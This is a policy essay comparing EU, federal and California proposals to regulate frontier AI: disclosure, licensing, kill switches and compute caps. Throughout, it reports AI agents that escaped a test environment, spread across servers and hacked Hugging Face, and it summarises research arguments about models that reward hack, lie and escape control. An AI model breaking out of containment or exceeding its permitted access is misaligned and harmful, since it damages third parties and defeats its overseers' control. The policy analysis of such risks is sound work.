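CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the European Union's AI Act covers more models than any American state law and a wider set of harms, including violations of rights and damage to the environment. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

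Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

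These duties are vague, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. A company that signs agrees to send the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model before putting the model on the market. It must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must usually bring in independent evaluators. It must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show their compliance in some other way.

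The European system goes well beyond disclosure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. However, providers do not need official approval before releasing a model.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, over the agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. The argument is stronger for the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing to the public that month.

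Both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong, and regulators are now using those accounts to investigate the companies. A company that expects this might publish less. This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, because a company should not benefit from keeping quiet.

The largest difference from California is in the fines. The Commission can fine a provider 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is

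0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is less than 15 minutes of revenue for the same company. The attorney general would have to prove well over a thousand violations to match the European maximum. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum. In 2023 Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under European data protection law, which was a record at the time but only about a quarter of what the law allowed. Even a tenth of the AI Act's maximum would be €120 million in this example, enough to matter to a company.

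### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal for disclosure and audits began in June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put it forward. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft contained rules for frontier developers, a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on model development.

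The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws.

On 23 July, four days after an alert led OpenAI's staff to the Hugging Face break-in, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security and sorts developers by size:

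- Every frontier developer, again defined by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- Large developers have had more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it.
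- Very large developers have had more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

A company with an undemanding framework could easily pass the annual compliance audit, but the licensed verifier can object to the framework itself. The verifier examines internal use as well as releases. It reports to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

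But the standard the verifier applies is weak. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

and a developer could plausibly promise benefits many times larger. The model would pass, although few people would accept that chance from a chemical plant. The under secretary could set stricter requirements by regulation.

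The definition of an incident is much better than California's because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its parameters, even if no one is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have qualified. If the 72-hour reporting period had started with the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 22 July.

The bill has some odd gaps. It lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient. It contains no whistleblower protection. Very large developers don't need a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one that has room for clients. So even if Congress had passed the bill in July, the verifiers' first reports might not have arrived until 2028.

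| | First incident report | Required outside check | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 72 hours | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest | $1 million per violation per day |

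A fine of $1 million a day for a single violation would take more than three years to reach the European maximum in the example above. But unlike California's fines, daily fines give a company a reason to correct a violation quickly.

The July text also lets the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. An administration could no longer use export controls for this purpose, as critics suspect happened in June.

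The bill still overrides state law, though more narrowly than the draft did. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The word "new" is ambiguous, so the bill might block only later laws such as AB 1, or it might displace SB 53 as well. In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and bring their own suits against developers. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but asked for further improvements.

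LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on H.R. 9925 since its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Unless Congress passes H.R. 9925 before the current term ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

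### Whether disclosure can stop a dangerous release

A developer could comply with SB 53 and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The law allows it to publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so the public may get no warning. Nor does the law set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, even if the model is open-weight and nobody could undo the release.

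Defenders of disclosure argue that it influences a company before it decides whether to release a model. Once a company has published the conditions under which it would withhold a model, it must follow them, publicly weaken them or break the law. Customers, insurers and courts can use the published information, and officials can learn from it when to use their existing powers.

Events over the summer give this reply some support, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own models' break-ins. Disclosure works well against harms that start small and leave time to correct them, but it offers little protection if the first serious accident is an epidemic.

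The objection also overlooks dangers that arise before a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, so a veto over public releases would not have stopped them. An on-site evaluator might have, as might a prompt report in late May if it had reached someone who could act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send and may pass them on to other officials, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to stop.

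## Government approval and the power to block a release

California can fine a company for breaking the developer's own safety plan, but it cannot block the release of a dangerous model. Supporters of government approval want the most capable AI models to be treated like new medicines, which a regulator must approve before they are sold, and new types of aircraft, which the aviation authority must certify before they carry airline passengers. A weaker version relies on stop orders against particular models.

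### The argument for approval

A company can fix faulty accounting software after releasing it, but some harm, such as the release of a pathogen, cannot be undone. Delaying a model usually does less harm, since an overly cautious regulator only makes the public wait a few more months for it. Someone who thinks a wrong release is that much worse than a needless delay should accept many needless delays to avoid one wrong release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, uses this argument against treating AI like a workplace hazard. He writes that workplace hazards are "ordinary amounts of danger", while a mistake with frontier AI could mean a permanent loss of control over the future.

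Delaying a release can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would have sped up the search for a cancer treatment, some patients will die before the treatment arrives. So the case for blocking a release is strongest for models whose worst possible harm is far greater than the benefit of having them a few months earlier, and people disagree about which models those are.

The victims of an accident may also have had no say in the risk. A patient who takes a new medicine at least hopes to benefit from it, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A company weighs its own gains against its own losses, and it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could earn $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $3 trillion in damage to other people. The expected damage is

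0.01 × $3 trillion = $30 billion,

which is more than the release would earn. But even if the courts took everything the company had, its own expected loss would be only

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion.

A developer that cared only about its shareholders would release the model, even under a perfect liability law. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell gave this as a reason to regulate dangerous industries in advance. Anthropic's restraint with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that some developers care about more than their shareholders, but a rule also has to work for the least careful company.

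The United States has tried both approaches in drug law. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required a test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label was wrong, since "elixir" implied alcohol and the medicine contained none. Commerce Department officials also had to rely on a law written for another purpose last June, when they restricted Anthropic's models under export law because no statute dealt with dangerous models.

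Congress responded in 1938 with something close to a stop-order regime. A company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Under that law, thalidomide stayed off the American market only because one FDA examiner, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked its would-be seller for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

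A regulator that must approve every model also needs enough staff to test each one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement would be enforceable only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, because the agency would have to keep up with every frontier release. The paper also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

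A rough calculation shows how much depends on what needs approval. If five developers each released six models a year and each review took 30 days, the agency would have

5 × 6 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5

reviews under way at any time. That seems manageable. If each developer also had to submit two new internal versions a month, the additional load would be about ten reviews at a time, and a slow agency would hold up the companies' own research. Yet a rule that covered only public releases would miss dangerous internal models.

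### Licensing proposals before 2026

In 2023 licensing had support inside the industry. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful frontier models. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out the academic case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after deployment, and that such abilities spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, for which licensing was one option.

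In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing developers of models like GPT-4. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would have required these developers to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit licence applicants. To get a licence, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

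In September 2025, the two senators introduced a more cautious bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. They would have to take part in the tests to release a model, but would not have to pass them. The bill's stated purpose, according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), was to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later rules. The department would then draw up a plan for permanent oversight. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the plan would have to recommend licensing requirements and report on behaviour such as scheming, self-replication and automated AI development.

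LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the penalty for non-compliance at a minimum of $1 million a day, and shows that the bill got no further than referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so the minimum fine would have been less than 1 per cent of its revenue. The bill still looks sensible as a way to learn about the models. If Congress had passed it promptly, the government would have had a testing programme running before the summer of 2026.

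By then the administration was holding back models without any such law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes it as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may be too strong, since the well-documented cases are the two from June. Still, members of Congress could no longer assume that developers would be free from government interference if Congress did nothing.

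### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the most demanding of the new federal bills that stop short of a ban. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that developers set the rules for themselves even as their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy said more mildly that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use.

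*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and CAISI could limit the pace of development.

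Testing before internal deployment is the provision most relevant to the summer's incidents, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The OpenAI agents broke out during a safety test, and a government evaluator might have run the same test with the same faulty containment. But the evaluator, like the embedded evaluators in California's AB 1, might have caught the early warning signs and would have had no product launch to protect.

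The liability rule also addresses these incidents. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. It would not have to prove that if the SAFE AI Act makes a developer liable whenever its model does something unintended to an outsider. Developers would then have a reason to improve containment even where no official had required it. The rule would do less about deliberate criminal use of a model, and it could not make a company pay more than it has.

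The draft's worst problem is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed the act in March 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of it until September 2028. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have few new ways to find out which one to stop. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and rushed standards might be bad, but Congress could shorten the gap by starting with the tests and incident reports, which need less preparation than binding standards.

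The emergency power is also narrower than the permanent one. Jacobs described it as a "targeted" authority for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A model that would become dangerous only after criminals had spent months learning to use it might not meet that description.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by the Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues explain that the bill would create a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations, rather than government staff, would examine the model.

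Schiff had laid out his reasons three months earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He compared AI with social media, where he thought Congress had failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He wrote that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it" and called for truly independent monitors inside every AI company. He also warned against rules that would lock in monopolies, override important state laws or cede ground to China. He did not mention licensing then.

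Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is a good argument for the bill, even for people who dislike licensing, because a company refused a licence under a statute could at least find out which requirement it had failed. But the comparison is limited, because the administration has held back a few models, while a licensing law would put every covered release on hold by default.

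Under licensing, the official who decides on a release depends on the verifier's report, and a verifier who sees a model only shortly before release may miss what happened during training. Government evaluators testing on site would see more, but after a year of working beside the company's engineers, they might come to share the company's view of the risks. The Federal Aviation Administration had a more extreme version of this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

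Neither bill would override stronger state laws, nor would Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. That is a large change since the summer. But the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, and Trump could still veto anything it passes.

### The Senate talks and the kill switch

The bill with the most powerful backers has no published text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from September on talks between the Senate majority leader, John Thune, the chair of the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and a company could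 challenge the decision in federal court. The federal law would override state AI laws.

A duty of care can adapt to new dangers without an amendment, since a court asks what a careful developer would have done at the time. But it is hard to apply before anything has gone wrong. With only about five frontier developers, courts have no well-developed industry standard to compare a company with, and if all the developers do the same careless thing, a judge may conclude that it was normal practice.

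The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the talks as covering catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those threats, it would leave out cyberattacks and models that escape control, the dangers for which evidence had emerged that summer. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety.

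The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models already running. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that they cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed days earlier.

The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to the sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

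The requirement to keep a working kill switch is easy to defend. OpenAI's agents had spread across the company's own research cluster and other people's servers, and a company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may not know where all the copies are. A power to throttle is also useful, because an official whose only options are full operation and a complete shutdown will hesitate to act on uncertain evidence. But a kill switch doesn't help a company notice that something is wrong. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July, and didn't because nobody in charge knew what the agents were doing.

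### The draft Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and reflected a framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

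The draft sets out a narrow test for blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists the conditions:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

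To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Under the instructions to the judge quoted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

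Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft lists only the considerations on the other side, and a developer's lawyers will cite that list, though a sensible judge would surely consider the harm anyway, since the whole petition would be about it.

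The government would also have trouble gathering its evidence. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. But evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Even if the fee did not depend on the result, an evaluator would have a financial reason to please the developer, which chooses whom to hire the next year.

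The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act largely would. It would go further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Commerce could not tighten the rules either, so tightening them would take a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI said that the least Congress could do in return for overriding state law was to create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Hashim still found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

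Anthropic had good reasons to want a judge involved. It had just been subject to June's export controls, and the Pentagon had separately declared the company a security risk after a dispute over contract terms. Unlike an official, a judge has nothing to gain from demanding concessions and has to give reasons in public. This protection would also help a small developer with no allies in the White House.

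Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a post that Mowshowitz quotes at length. The draft was a translation of the company's framework for a few offices, he wrote, and left out some ideas that were too new for legislative language, such as those in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on pacing AI development. His replies to four main criticisms included these:

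- **On state laws**, he conceded that the wording was "not precise enough". The company would revise it to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.
- **On blocking**, he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace or chemical hazards. He defended a meaningful standard of proof but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".
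- **On thresholds**, he said that the company had copied California's numbers, which did not limit anyone's liability, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

Mowshowitz takes the danger of official abuse seriously but still thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, subject to a quick court challenge. He points out that Cimino's own comparison supports this. Under section 13 of the federal workplace safety law, a judge can grant the government a temporary order, lasting at most five days, before hearing the employer.

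The two sides are therefore closer than their anger suggests. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model for a few days on its own authority, after which the model would return unless a judge extended the order. A wrongly blocked company would lose a week's sales of one product. Cimino's reply would be compatible with this system, but the leaked draft was not, because it required Commerce to persuade a judge before blocking a model.

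Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's clause barring every other agency and official from suspending a model. If export controls still applied, the administration could ignore the court procedure and repeat what it did in June, and Anthropic would have given up state regulation without getting the protection it wanted.

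### A model that could cause $600 million in damage

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and run it on its own computers. Tests suggest criminals could use it for cyberattacks on payment companies, at a cost of about $600 million. The attackers would need around six months to prepare, and nothing in the tests suggests that anyone would die. The table shows what could happen under each text, including two laws already in force.

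| Text | Who could stop the release | On what proof | How fast | This model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls, as used in June | Commerce Department | No published standard for models | At once | Could be stopped |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Restriction is necessary and appropriate | No fixed deadline | Could be stopped, in the EU only |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | By order | Probably not stopped |
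| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable, imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 people | When the court rules | Not stopped |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | System can cause catastrophic harm | By order, after consultation | Depends on whether $600 million is catastrophic |
| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | Secretary of commerce | Serious and immediate danger | By emergency order | Probably not stopped |
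| SAFE AI Act, after 18 months | Secretary of commerce | Unacceptable danger under federal standards | Before deployment | Depends on the standards |
| MONITOR Act | The licensing authority | Developer has not won approval | No order needed | Could be stopped |
| Senate talks | Government, with a challenge in court | Model judged unsafe | Undecided | Unclear if the bill covers cyberattacks |

The case meets neither the size nor the timing requirement in Anthropic's draft. The evaluator would have no imminent risk to report within 72 hours, and Commerce would have nothing to take to court. If the draft did displace export controls, the government would have less power over this model than it has now. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which also rules out export controls for this purpose, would have the same effect. The Foundation for American Innovation sees Commerce's being able to intervene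 only when a catastrophic risk is imminent as one of that bill's advantages.

The developer would still face some pressure. The licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could recommend stronger safeguards, and the National Security Agency might examine the model under the voluntary June order, if the company offered it. In either case, the company could disregard the advice and release the model on schedule.

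A damage threshold can also sort models in an odd order, because it counts the size of a harm and not its probability. Suppose attacks using this model are 90 per cent likely, while another model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1.5 billion in damage. The expected losses are

0.9 × $600 million = $540 million

and

0.02 × $1.5 billion = $30 million.

The first model is 18 times worse on this measure, but only the second could meet a $1 billion threshold. A legislator could cover the first model by lowering the threshold for likely harms, or by adding up the damage from all the attacks a model makes possible. California's law counts damage from a single incident, so three separate attacks that each did $600 million in damage would not meet its threshold, despite totaling $1.8 billion.

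Nobody could estimate the damage as precisely as $600 million. A more realistic test report might estimate that it would probably be between $200 million and $2 billion, with a 25 per cent chance of exceeding $1 billion. A judge who wanted proof that the damage would more likely than not exceed the threshold would refuse to block the model, but a licensing official could refuse to approve the model on the same evidence, because the MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the developer. Most risks will be uncertain, and for those the burden of proof may matter more than the statute's damage threshold.

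The word "imminent" has a similar effect, and the workplace safety law defines it better. Under that law, a danger is imminent if it could cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. In the invented case, the danger might not qualify, because the developer could still withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards during the six months the criminals need. If the developer were about to publish the model's parameters, no later order could remove the danger, and the last chance to act would be before the release.

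## Limits on the pace of development, and bans

If the government blocks a release, the developer still has the model, and its employees can use it to build the next one. People who fear that a future system will escape human control therefore think licensing comes too late. They want to limit how fast companies develop AI, or to forbid some systems.

### The danger before release

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a full version of the argument. The institute has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

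Scher and colleagues argue that companies are unlikely to learn how to control a system smarter than its makers before one of them builds it. Their first reason is that training sets a model's parameters automatically, so nobody can directly give the model a particular goal or predict how it will act in a situation unlike its training. Their second is that companies have tried hard to stop models from reward hacking and lying to users, without success.

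Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to learn. The paper suggests that it could lead to far superhuman systems within months or a few years. By the time a company applied for a licence, a dangerous model might have been running on its computers for months. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for clear evidence may not get it until a model has done damage.

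A careful company can't solve the problem by slowing down on its own, because its rivals would overtake it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point at a press conference on 7 December: "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind" (quoted in White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

The events of 2026 support part of the argument. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, and says the company has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The attack is good evidence that companies lose track of their models. But the agents behind it were trying to do well on a test, and OpenAI could have shut them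 down, so the attack is much weaker evidence that a more capable model would escape permanently.

It is also uncertain when a limit would need to start. The median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher in *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all fall in 2027. Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. A limit that starts in 2027 could be several years early or slightly too late.

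### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as the ASSURE Act. He described it as "a mechanism to pace AI development when capabilities outpace safety", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

Its limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". To qualify, a company must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and must have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving companies, but did not name them.

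Lifland and colleagues, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project and advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027:

- **A cap on research computing.** The developer may use no more than a certain percentage of its computing for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A delay before internal use.** For a certain period after the last change to a frontier model's parameters, the developer may not use the model to automate frontier research or use its output to improve frontier training methods. It may still train and test the model, sell access to it, and run it for safety and security work.

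The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank, so any example has to assume them. Suppose a developer can perform 10²⁷ operations a month, roughly the output of a million Nvidia H100 chips, and uses 60 per cent of them for frontier research. If the legislature set the cap at 40 per cent, the developer could use

0.40 × 10²⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ operations

a month for research. That is a third less than the 6 × 10²⁶ it used before. It could use the rest to serve customers or make its models safer.

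But the cap limits a share, so the allowance grows with the company. If the developer increased its computing by half, it could again use

0.40 × 1.5 × 10²⁷ = 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A company that doubled its computing every year would reach that point in about seven months. A fixed percentage therefore causes only one delay, and the state would have to keep lowering it to cause more. The bill allows for this, since California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

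Now suppose that the delay is three months and the developer last changes a model's parameters on 1 May. Customers can use the model at once, but the company's own researchers can't use it for frontier research until 1 August. If a new generation of models takes nine months to build, this is a modest inconvenience. If AI does the research and a generation takes two months, the company could get through six generations a year without the delay. If each generation had to wait for the one before, it would get through only

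12 ÷ (2 + 3) = 2.4.

The real effect would be smaller, because the researchers could keep using older models while they waited. Still, the example shows why Lifland and colleagues like combining the cap with the delay. The cap slows research immediately, and the delay matters most once AI does the research.

From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit progress in other ways, or require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. To inform these decisions, developers would publish monthly reports on their models' abilities, their computing use, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work.

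For each violation, the attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, even a tenth of 1 per cent would be $40 million a day, far more than the fines in any American law or bill described so far.

SB 27's April start date is ambitious. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. To take effect in April, the bill would have to pass within three months of the session's start as an urgency statute, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has expressed support for new AI safety measures, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), but that does not commit him to signing SB 27.

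### Measuring and avoiding the cap

Research computing is hard to measure. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Chips differ, so a company with several kinds could run its research on whichever kind gave the lowest count for the same useful work. It also isn't always obvious what counts as research. The same AI agent might fix both the software that trains new models and the billing system.

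Supporters can reply that companies already separate research from other spending when they claim tax credits, and that auditors check those claims. Even a rough measure could reveal a company that used twice its allowance. But SB 27 would not require independent verification of the monthly reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator could not audit companies itself in the meantime. The legislature could easily fix this by requiring verification from the start.

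The exemption for smaller models is a more serious problem. Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company might do its research with models just below that threshold. Lifland and colleagues suspect that a new model of that size can already beat the older, larger models allowed under the delay. That would require very fast progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed for a given ability has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, it would take about two years before a new model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match an older one trained with 10²⁶. But progress may have sped up since, and a small model can also be trained on a large one's answers. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

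A developer could also let other companies do the AI research. A start-up could use the developer's newest model for this research without delay, and the start-up's computing wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. If the developer then bought the start-up or licensed its discoveries, it would have avoided both limits.

Lifland and colleagues admire the bill but think that, "quite optimistically", it might provide an extra year or so. Mowshowitz endorses it, though he says that a year ago he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He rejects the charge that such rules protect the leading companies from competition, because their smaller rivals would face no limits. Some employees of the leading companies have welcomed the bill, but the OpenAI employee known as Roon has doubts about capping a share of computing.

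### Moratoriums and bans

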